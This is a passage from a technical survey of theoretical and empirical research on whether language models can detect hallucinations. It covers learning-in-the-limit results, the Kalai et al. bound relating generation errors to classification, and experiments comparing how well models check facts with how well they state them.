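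So, for countable collections of infinite languages, detection from true statements alone is possible in exactly the same cases as generation with exact breadth. Detection is harder than generation only when the generator is free to leave out true statements. If every statement eventually gets a label, the learner can identify *K* and produce all of it, so both detection and generation with exact breadth become possible for every countable collection.

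### How much breadth is too much

Some weaker kinds of breadth are easier to achieve than detection. A generator has approximate breadth if it produces nothing false and misses only finitely many true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that approximate breadth is possible exactly when a collection meets a weaker form of Angluin's condition, which the collection of regular languages still does not meet.

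To see the difference, suppose that either all the integers are true or all but one are. At step *t*, the generator checks the first *t* integers in some fixed order and excludes any that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It can produce all the other unlisted integers. If there is a false integer, the adversary never lists it, so the generator excludes it from some step on. The generator misses at most *t* true integers at step *t*, so it has approximate breadth.

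Detection is impossible for the same collection. Suppose the detector has to judge a generator that can produce every integer. The adversary lists the integers but holds one back until the detector outputs "hallucinates". The adversary then lists that integer, holds back the first one not yet listed, and repeats. If the detector eventually stops outputting "hallucinates", the integer still held back is false, and the detector has wrongly accepted a generator that can produce it. Otherwise, all the integers are true, and the detector has wrongly flagged the generator infinitely many times.

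The generator in this example may never stop changing which integers it excludes. Kalavasis and colleagues also considered stable generators, whose set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. These generators can achieve even approximate breadth only for collections that allow identification.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei (2025) relaxed breadth further by letting the generator miss infinitely many true statements. They put the true statements in a fixed order and measure the fraction of the first *n* that the generator ever outputs, as *n* grows. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, this fraction can be zero for the original algorithm by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, but a later one by Kleinberg and Wei achieves at least one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator is not allowed to repeat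 the adversary's examples, which can make up half of the true statements. The measure counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run in which new examples keep arriving, so it does not describe what a finished model can produce.

The table compares these tasks for countable collections of infinite languages.

| Task | Collections that allow it |
|---|---|
| Produce new true statements | All |
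| Output at least half of the true statements over an endless run | All |
| Be able to produce all but finitely many true statements | Those that meet the weakened Angluin condition |
| Be able to produce every unseen true statement | Those that meet Angluin's condition |
| Detect hallucinations from true statements alone | Those that meet Angluin's condition |
| Detect hallucinations when every statement eventually has a label | All |

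### Safety, sample sizes and error rates

Anastasopoulos and colleagues add a second unknown language *H* of harmful statements. The learner sees labelled examples from both languages and must produce members of *K* that are not in *H*. If there are only finitely many of these, it must output a special symbol instead. They prove that this task is at least as hard as identification, because a learner could use a safe generator to compare candidate languages. Having it generate members of one language that are not in another would show whether the first lies inside the second. The learner could then put smaller candidates ahead of larger ones and identify *K*.

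This result is about generation, but the problem has the same form as detection. The safe generator may have to determine whether *K* lies wholly inside *H*, just as a detector has to determine whether *G* lies wholly inside *K*. The task becomes tractable if every choice of *K* and *H* is guaranteed to leave infinitely many safe statements, because the generator then never has to check whether any exist.

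Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, study only generation. They ask how many examples it needs when the collection of languages is finite, which depends on how many strings the languages share. They prove that no program can calculate a sufficient number for every pair of infinite context-free languages. Their proof turns any program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after *t* steps. Anyone who knew a sufficient number could therefore work out how long to wait before concluding that the program never stops.

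For regular languages, the number of examples needed can be calculated, but it may be enormous. If three languages over a two-letter alphabet can each be recognised by a machine with 10 states, the paper's general bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, and the paper shows that bounds of roughly this form are unavoidable in the worst case. Generation can therefore be possible in theory but infeasible in practice. These numbers don't carry over to detection, where even with two candidate languages there may be no point at which the detector's answer is certain.

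Panigrahi and colleagues let the generator keep making errors forever, in up to a given fraction of steps. For every fraction above zero, they construct a collection that allows generation at that error rate but not at any lower one. All these collections are uncountable, since generators for countable collections can eventually stop making errors. The result doesn't settle anything about detection, but the paper's distinction between wrong steps and false statements matters for measuring hallucinations. A generator can be wrong in very few steps even if most of the different statements it outputs are false, because it can repeat the true ones more often.

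### Detecting a rate of error

Karbasi and colleagues leave open the task of detecting only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Solving it would often be enough, because most users can tolerate a few errors.

A threshold below one half doesn't help in the original integer example. Suppose the generator can produce every integer, and the order for measuring density is 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. If the true language is *B*ₙ, every integer above *n* is false, so the density of errors is one half. If all the integers are true, the density is zero. The detector still has to distinguish these cases, and the adversary can defeat it with the same strategy as before. But if at most one integer can be false, the density of errors is zero in every possible world, so the detector can immediately answer that the density is below the threshold. Whether a threshold helps therefore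 depends on how many of the generator's outputs are false in the worlds that the detector can't rule out.

With labels, the detector can count errors. It goes through the generator's outputs in the chosen order, stops before the first one without a label, and calculates what fraction is false. If this fraction approaches a limit other than the threshold itself, the verdict is eventually right. In practice, a developer can estimate how often a model gives false answers by having experts check a random sample. With 1,000 answers, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. This works however many possible worlds there are, but it does not identify the errors among the unchecked answers.

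### What a larger model can change

Under these theorems, scale can matter only by affecting whether their assumptions hold. A larger detector may reach the right verdict sooner, but the theorems don't limit how long a detector can take, so they neither rule this out nor give any reason to expect it. A larger detector also can't make the evidence it needs arrive sooner. If the examples so far are equally compatible with a generator that is always right and one that errs, a larger detector has no more information than a smaller one.

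A larger model may also have more of the prior knowledge that can make detection possible, but that knowledge has to be correct. A detector that wrongly assumes no number above 1,000 is true will flag a generator for printing 1,500, even if 1,500 is true.

Large models can also supply labels much more cheaply than people. But Theorem 2.3 assumes the labels are correct, and a model that labels statements as true or false is already acting as a detector. Using its labels to prove that detection is possible would be circular unless the labels can be checked independently.

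*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a way to get negative examples without anyone judging them. The algorithm starts with a generator that covers the whole true language but also produces a vast number of falsehoods. Random samples from this generator are almost certainly false, so the algorithm treats them all as negative examples, uses them to learn a narrower generator, and repeats. This relies on falsehoods greatly outnumbering truths, so a model that is usually right can't produce its own negative examples this way.

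Scaling up the generator can make generation harder if developers use the extra capacity to answer more kinds of question. The generator can then stay silent less often, and that option is what made generation easier than detection.

If a collection of possible worlds fails Angluin's condition, no detector of any size can learn from true statements alone to judge every generator correctly in all of them. Labelled errors make this possible, but even a very large detector that checks outputs one at a time can't prove that a generator with infinitely many outputs never hallucinates.

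## The statistical argument that generating is at least as hard as checking

The theorems so far are about whether a detector ever stops making mistakes. Kalai and colleagues instead compare the error rates of a generator and a classifier. They prove that a generator with few errors, and with probabilities that match its training text, also works as a good classifier of valid and invalid statements. Generating is therefore at least as hard as one kind of checking, in which the false statements are chosen at random rather than taken from the generator's own mistakes.

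### The Is-It-Valid task

The paper starts with a finite set of plausible strings and divides it into valid strings, *V*, and errors, *E*. For birthdays, the plausible strings are all the claims that give a person a date. For each person, *V* contains the one true claim and *E* contains the 364 false ones, ignoring leap years. The training text contains only valid strings, though some appear more often than others. Real training text contains mistakes, but the researchers wanted to show that a generator would err even without them.

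They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The misclassification rate, errᵢᵢᵥ, is the share of statements that a classifier labels incorrectly. It equals the average of the share of valid statements the classifier rejects and the share of errors it accepts. A classifier that rejects everything has a rate of 50%.

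A language model can do this task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every string. Kalai and colleagues accept a string if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often.

### The bound and its proof

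Corollary 1 of the paper holds for any generator:

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the generator outputs an error. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ, compares the generator's output with the training text. If strings above the threshold make up 90% of the output but only 85% of the training text, δ is 5 percentage points.

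The proof treats the errors that the classifier accepts and the valid strings that it rejects separately. Each accepted error adds exactly 1/(2|*E*|) to errᵢᵢᵥ, because errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. The classifier accepts a string only if the generator produces it with probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

Now suppose the rejected valid strings make up 20% of the training text. They add 10 points to errᵢᵢᵥ. Since the training text contains no errors, exactly 20% of it is below the threshold, so the share of the generator's output below the threshold must be within δ of 20%. Valid strings below the threshold make up only a small share of the output, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the threshold must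 be errors, which therefore make up at least 20% − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ of the output. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong, the generator must produce false birthdays at least 19.7% of the time, less δ. The factor of two appears because errors make up only half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ can't go much above 50%, whereas err can reach 100%. It therefore doesn't mean that generating is twice as hard as checking.

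Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts, where the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If "I don't know" counts as valid, each birthday question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones, and the 19.7% falls to about 19.5%.

### What calibration requires

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. δ measures a weak form of calibration, because it compares the generator with the training text at only one threshold. A model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing from that text.

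Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. It minimises a loss that falls as the model gives the training text a higher probability. In the example with 90% and 85%, the developers could lower this loss by slightly reducing every probability above the threshold and raising the others to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss. So δ should be close to zero if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and training has reached a point where small changes no longer lower the loss.

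A generator can still avoid errors by giving up calibration. The paper's example is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for models that stay calibrated. Post-training, in which developers later make a model more helpful and accurate, can reduce both calibration and hallucination, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

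In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the claim that generating is harder than classifying only to calibrated models. They add that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, so the guarantee may not cover the chatbots people use.

### Facts that appear only once

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), gives a more concrete minimum for the error rate. It covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. It proves that a calibrated model hallucinates on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

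The reason is that facts seen once indicate how many facts the sample has missed, an idea from Turing that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the birthday claims in a large sample are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further claims will be about people whose birthdays haven't come up yet. A calibrated generator has to state birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and it can only guess the dates.

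The 2025 paper derives the same result from the Is-It-Valid task. For a person missing from the training text, a classifier that accepts all 365 dates accepts every wrong date, and one that accepts none rejects the right date. If it accepts only some dates, its rates of accepting wrong dates and rejecting the right one still average 50%, because nothing in the data favours the right date. So errᵢᵢᵥ is at least about half the share of missing facts. Corollary 1 doubles this bound, so the generative error rate is at least about the full share.

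With a probability of at least 99%, the result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the generator's error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the term with *N* is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is almost useless. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated generator whose error rate, for large *N*, is at most about the singleton rate, so the true minimum can't be much higher than the bound they proved.

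The result depends on the kind of fact. Published papers usually appear in many reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references, even though models were known to do so. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause, in which case a larger model could make fewer of these errors. But a larger model still can't learn a birthday that its training text never mentions.

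More training data may not remove the problem either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset gets. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain no errors, and they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't prevent hallucination, and neither does collecting more data, as long as the model keeps innovating.

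Their proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. The assumption also rules out detection from the start, since a detector with only the same data would have no basis for flagging one unseen statement over another.

### Errors that a better model can avoid

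Some errors come from the model's design rather than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong on them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

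The general version of this argument considers the best classifier that a given type of model could provide, with any parameters and any threshold. If even that classifier makes many mistakes, every generator of the same type must too, apart from the correction terms. A larger model may be able to represent distinctions that a smaller one can't, which would lower the best classifier's error rate.

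Reasoning before answering can also lower it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. They suggest that spelling helps because language models receive text in chunks, not as single letters.

### Reading the bound backwards

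Rearranging Corollary 1 turns a minimum for the generator's error rate into a maximum for the classifier's:

errᵢᵢᵥ ≤ ½ · (err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ)

If a generator produces false birthdays 2% of the time and δ is 1%, its classifier gets at most 1.6% of the Is-It-Valid test wrong. The theory predicts that as generators improve and stay calibrated, the classifiers built from them will also become good at separating true statements from random falsehoods.

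A good classifier doesn't guarantee a good generator in the same way. Suppose a classifier accepts every true birthday and only 1% of the false ones, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 0.5%. For each person, it accepts the right date and an average of between three and four wrong ones. A generator that picks at random among the accepted dates would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. A classifier can be accurate on average and still accept too many wrong answers, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

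A checker that misses almost nothing would solve this problem. Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no statistical reason for a model to contradict a source text it was given, because if it can recognise such mistakes by comparing its output to the source, it can discard them.

The Is-It-Valid classifier is harder to use on real text than in theory. It needs the generator's probabilities, which a text interface may not provide. The result on arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. In ordinary language, a true statement can have many wordings, each with a low probability, so a threshold on the probability of a single string could reject all of them.

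### Random errors and the generator's own

The bigger limitation is that the generator would rarely make most of the random errors. In the version with prompts, the threshold for birthdays is 1/364, or about 0.3%. If a model wrongly gives 1 January as someone's birthday one time in ten, the classifier accepts that date as valid. This hardly affects the Is-It-Valid score, because 1 January makes up only one in 364 of the random errors about that person. But a user who asks for the birthday will get that wrong answer a tenth of the time.

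To see how far the two can diverge, suppose the training distribution mentions many people equally often, and a generator knows the birthdays of 80% of them. The table compares four ways the generator could handle the other 20%. The last two columns give the share of errors flagged by the classifier built from the generator.

| Treatment of the unknown birthdays | Generator's error rate | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Random errors flagged | Generator's own errors flagged |
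|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 | 19.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Splits evenly between the right date and one wrong one | 10% | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date for a person | 20% | 20% | 0 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Never mentions these people | 0% | 20% | 0 | 100% | No errors |

The generator that spreads its probability evenly gives each date slightly less than the threshold, so the classifier flags all the generator's errors but also rejects the right dates for the same people. The generator that splits its probability between two dates is just as well calibrated, and its classifier gets more than 99.9% of the Is-It-Valid test right. Yet this classifier misses every error the generator makes, because the generator gives each wrong date half the total probability for that person, far above the threshold.

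Raising the threshold would catch those errors but would also reject the right dates. It wouldn't help with the generator that always gives the same wrong date, because that date has exactly the same probability as the true birthdays the generator has learned. This is consistent with the bound because the generator is badly calibrated.

Common ways of grading models encourage this third kind of behaviour. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, the best strategy is always to give the most likely answer, even if it is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model trained to do well on them may give its best guess every time, and when that guess is wrong, the classifier accepts it because its probability is high. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong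 answer in advance. If it loses three points for a wrong answer and gains one for a right answer, guessing raises its expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The bound therefore guarantees nothing about self-detection when a generator makes the same mistake repeatedly, but it doesn't rule it out. A detector can use more than the probability of one string. Kalai and Vempala cite studies that found signs of hallucination in a model's internal activations or in its answers to further questions. They consider this compatible with their theory, because a model trained to predict text may guess even if it has information showing that its answer is only a guess.

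### Criticism of the argument

A 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, raises the concern that the link between generating and classifying is trivial, because choosing a threshold turns any set of probabilities into a classifier. The post's author also questions whether purely random facts explain real hallucinations, and asks how the theory handles model capacity. The post covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, and its author says it is not a final judgement.

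The construction is as simple as the post suspects, but the inequality still gives a definite minimum error rate for calibrated models when the facts are arbitrary. The worry that the result is empty is more justified if someone uses it as evidence about detection in general, because the classifier uses only the generator's own probabilities. The paper covers model capacity with the trigram example and the general argument about the best available classifier, but it doesn't estimate how quickly errors fall as models grow.

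The post also tests newer models on the birthday question. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both abstained. DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times in a row, but abstained when the prompt offered that option. The post raises the question of why leading models hallucinate much less than before if developers train for benchmarks that reward guessing. The 2026 paper gives evidence that this incentive exists. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. But GPT-5-mini also shows that developers don't always follow the incentive.

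Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, objects that OpenAI's summary of the research confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. The theorem avoids this confusion by assuming that the training text is entirely valid, so a model that imitated it perfectly would make only true statements. In real text, a popular misconception may be more common than its correction. A generator trained on such text could give the misconception a high probability, and the classifier built from it would label it as true.

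In the same OpenAI summary, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. They also say no model of any size will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer it could find.

### Why the two theories don't conflict

Karbasi and colleagues rank detection as the harder task and Kalai and colleagues rank generation as harder, but they define both tasks differently.

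| | Karbasi and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the detector | Can the generator ever produce a falsehood? | Is this statement valid? |
| Labels | No labelled errors in the impossibility theorem, all statements labelled in the positive one | Labels define and score the test |
| Demand on the generator | No falsehoods, but it may omit true statements | Calibration, with δ measuring any shortfall |
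| Falsehoods that matter | Any that the generator can produce | Random ones |
| Choice of examples | An adversary chooses the order | Random draws from a fixed distribution |
| Standard of success | No wrong verdicts from some finite step onwards | A low average error rate |

Labels matter less to this comparison than they seem to. The Is-It-Valid task includes labelled errors, but the generator used as its classifier was trained only on valid text. It rejects statements it gives low probability, including some true ones. These mistakes add only a little to the error rate in the Is-It-Valid task, but under Karbasi and colleagues' rules, a detector that keeps making them fails, even if they become very rare.

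The two theories also have different requirements for the generator. The generator in the table that never mentions the unknown 20% avoids falsehoods by omission, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does, but its δ of 20% shows that it isn't calibrated. If it had to mention those people as often as the training text does, it would have to guess. The breadth requirement in *On the Limits of Language Generation* has a similar effect, although, unlike calibration, it concerns which statements a generator can produce rather than how often it produces them.

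Karbasi and colleagues compare a demanding form of detection with an easy form of generation, while Kalai and colleagues do the reverse. Neither theorem determines how well a detector can judge individual answers when the generator itself made the errors, as is usually the case when someone checks a chatbot.

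## Experiments that compare answering and checking in the same model

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A model that judges better than it produces should catch some of its own hallucinations. Theory doesn't guarantee that a model judges better, because a model can give a repeated mistake as high a probability as a fact. Researchers have therefore had to measure the gap.

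In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly what training text about those facts each model had seen. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and could often still recognise it after they could no longer state it. But the researchers supplied the false answers in these tests. Experiments in which models judge their own answers give more mixed results.

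### Facts, puzzles and prose

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational and aesthetic ones. A factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A model only has to choose between "true" and "false" to confirm that Paris is the capital of France, but it has to choose from its whole vocabulary to name the capital.

Computational gaps arise in problems such as sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in. A person who can recognise great prose but can't write it has an aesthetic gap. Aesthetic gaps are hard to study because nobody can measure the quality of prose objectively. Invented birthdays and court cases involve factual gaps, and wrong sums involve computational ones.

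### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as politics and medicine. One is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The smaller models have 3 to 4 billion parameters and the larger ones 11 to 14 billion.

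The training text contained only statements. After training, the researchers asked each model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether a false candidate does. They asked for each verdict both as "is this correct?" and as "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't score well by agreeing with everything. They scored checking by balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria. Scores on these questions barely changed during training, so the models had not simply learned to say yes to Hoibalbali.

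All eight models learned to check the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, their accuracy was well above chance at checking but still near zero at stating. A model at this stage will give a wrong answer if asked for the cure, but would often recognise the right one. The larger models learned faster and closed the gap sooner, while Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, never closed it. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell which facts a model can recognise but not yet state.

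The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts.

In a separate experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to each fact and rewrote all its training sentences to match. The models began to state the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences include no statement that the old answer is wrong, so this is a practical example of the difficulty with learning from true statements alone. Such a model would rarely produce the outdated answer itself, but it would be poor at detecting outdated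 answers in someone else's text.

These experiments are limited because the researchers added the facts after the models' main training, and they used short, clear sentences, which are easier to learn from than most real text.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were trained on, so they chose real facts, some of which people write about much more than others. They asked for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made the false candidates by altering the true answers, for example changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

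The results fit three stages, which depend on how much text there is about a fact. With too little, a model can neither state the fact nor check it. With somewhat more, it can check the fact but not reliably state it. With enough, it can do both, and the gap between checking and stating closes. Models reached the last stage earliest for share prices, later for basketball, and never fully for lottery numbers. They were generally further along for recent events than for old ones, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to the growth of the web.

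Basketball games from around 2013 show the middle stage. GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If the model judged one true and one false score for the same game, it would accept only the true one about 70% of the time, only the false one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. These estimates are calculated from the two checking rates and assume that the verdicts are independent.

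If larger models need fewer mentions to learn a fact, as they needed fewer passes through the data in the controlled experiments, then each fact should move through these stages as models grow. A larger model could check a rare fact that a small model can't recognise, and a still larger one could state it. The gap between checking and answering would then move to rarer facts instead of disappearing. Nobody can test this precisely on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 without knowing their training data. It also can't hold for facts that never appear in the training text, such as the missing birthdays in Kalai and Vempala's theory.

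### How much of the gap is guessing

Guessing works much better for checking facts than for stating them. A model that guesses the final score of a basketball game will almost always be wrong, but one that guesses whether a given score is correct will be right half the time. Suppose a model correctly judges every fact it can state and guesses on the rest. If it can state a share *g* of the facts, it will score *g* + (1 − *g*)/2 at checking. It can't recognise any facts that it can't state, yet it scores (1 − *g*)/2 higher at checking than at stating.

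The table compares this prediction with the averages Davidson and colleagues report over the three kinds of fact, for models set to low reasoning effort. The last column is calculated from the first.

| Model | Facts stated correctly | True candidates accepted | False candidates rejected | Average checking score | Score predicted by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
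| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Every model except Nano, which did worse than a coin toss, scored within about two points of the prediction. The averages therefore give no evidence that these models recognise facts they can't state. They also don't support the claim that the gap is wider in smaller models, because guessing alone would produce the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues propose subtracting 50 points from the checking score to correct for chance, but a perfect checker would then score 50 while a perfect answerer scores 100, so the two scores still aren't comparable.

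The gap remains in some cases, though. For the 2013 basketball games, guessing predicts a checking score of 75%, but GPT-5.4 scored 84%. Poor results on lottery numbers could cancel out gains like this in the overall average. The invented facts give the clearest evidence, because some models checked them well above chance when they could state almost none of them.

In the table, larger models in both families also reject a larger share of the false candidates, a benefit of scale that doesn't depend on the gap. This share is the error recall for these candidates, and it rises from 29% to 64% in GPT-5.4 and from 56% to 83% in Gemini 3. But the false candidates were the same kind of altered numbers for every model, so they don't become more convincing as the model grows, whereas its own mistakes might.

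Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much. The share of facts the models could state hardly changed. GPT-5.4 Mini's acceptance of true candidates rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%, so it had mostly become more likely to accept any candidate. Results for the larger Gemini models changed little.

Some models refused to answer questions they were likely to get wrong, but none refused to judge a proposed answer. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, declined most questions about lottery numbers but still judged proposed numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes treated the question as a probable test for hallucinations. In one such response, the model judged old lottery numbers to be probably made up because they were so specific. A correct verdict reached this way would not show whether the model had learned the numbers.

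Checking such facts with a second model may not help much. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share price in only 3% of cases, but that is more than three times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

The researchers also looked for the "multi-verse" state in these models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song held a certain rank in a given week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. The odds that a model rejected such a claim were about 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. In GPT-5.4 it was stronger for earlier weeks than for later ones, as expected if old answers linger after an update. In Gemini 3 Flash it was about equally strong for both, which looks more like a confusion of dates.

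### A model's own answers

Davidson and colleagues define two measures of checking. The first applies to answers that a user proposes. If a share *a* of these are false, the checking score is (1 − *a*) times the share of true answers the model accepts, plus *a* times the share of false answers it rejects. Their results use *a* = ½, which makes the score equal to balanced accuracy.

The second measure covers self-detection, where the model judges its own answers and *a* becomes its own error rate. The gap is its checking score minus the share of questions it answers correctly. This gap can be large even when the verdicts carry no information. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly and rejects every answer it gives, its verdicts are right 70% of the time, which produces a gap of 40 points.

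Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used a measure without this problem. They had a model write 128 answers to each question and rate each one, discarded the answers it rated poorly, and measured the gap between the accuracy of the remaining answers and the accuracy of all 128. If the ratings are uninformative, this gap is zero on average. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained, so that later training wouldn't affect the comparison.

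Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to factual questions. They used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly. Keeping only the 80% of answers that each model rated highest raised these figures by 0.04, 0.79 and 0.28 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model either learned the relevant fact in training or didn't.

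Davidson and colleagues reply that the models had probably been trained on these facts often enough for the gap to close. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest model got most of the questions wrong. It would work only if the model had learned nearly every answer either well or not at all.

The choice of false answers could also explain the result. Davidson and colleagues created theirs by altering a true answer, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one to which it already assigns a high probability. They note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". If a model's mistakes are more like "London" than "Banana", its score on false answers chosen by someone else will overestimate how well it detects its own.

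Song and colleagues' measure also doesn't test whether a model's ratings separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, because it only compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, and rates only its answers to the second as doubtful. A user could spot the hallucinations from these ratings, but the measure would show no gap because the model never wrote a correct answer to the second question for the filter to keep. The result on Natural Questions therefore shows that the models couldn't pick out their better answers to a question, but it leaves open whether their ratings could identify the questions they were likely to get wrong.

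### Self-knowledge and model size

Larger models seem to be better at telling which of their answers are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in areas such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. The researchers then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True".

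Most measures of how well models evaluated their own answers improved with size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking was improving faster than answering, since the larger models were also producing better answers. They found that models tended to consider their own answers too plausible, which made evaluating them harder. Models did significantly better when they were shown several of their other answers to the same question before judging one.

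The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before seeing any answer. The models did this well on questions similar to those in their training, but their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task. The models might have learned only which questions are hard for models in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that had different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so part of what each had learned was specific to itself.

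These results are compatible with the absence of a gap on Natural Questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested how well a model separated right from wrong answers across many questions, so a model could do well by recognising the questions it found hard. Doing so would not improve its score on Song and colleagues' measure.

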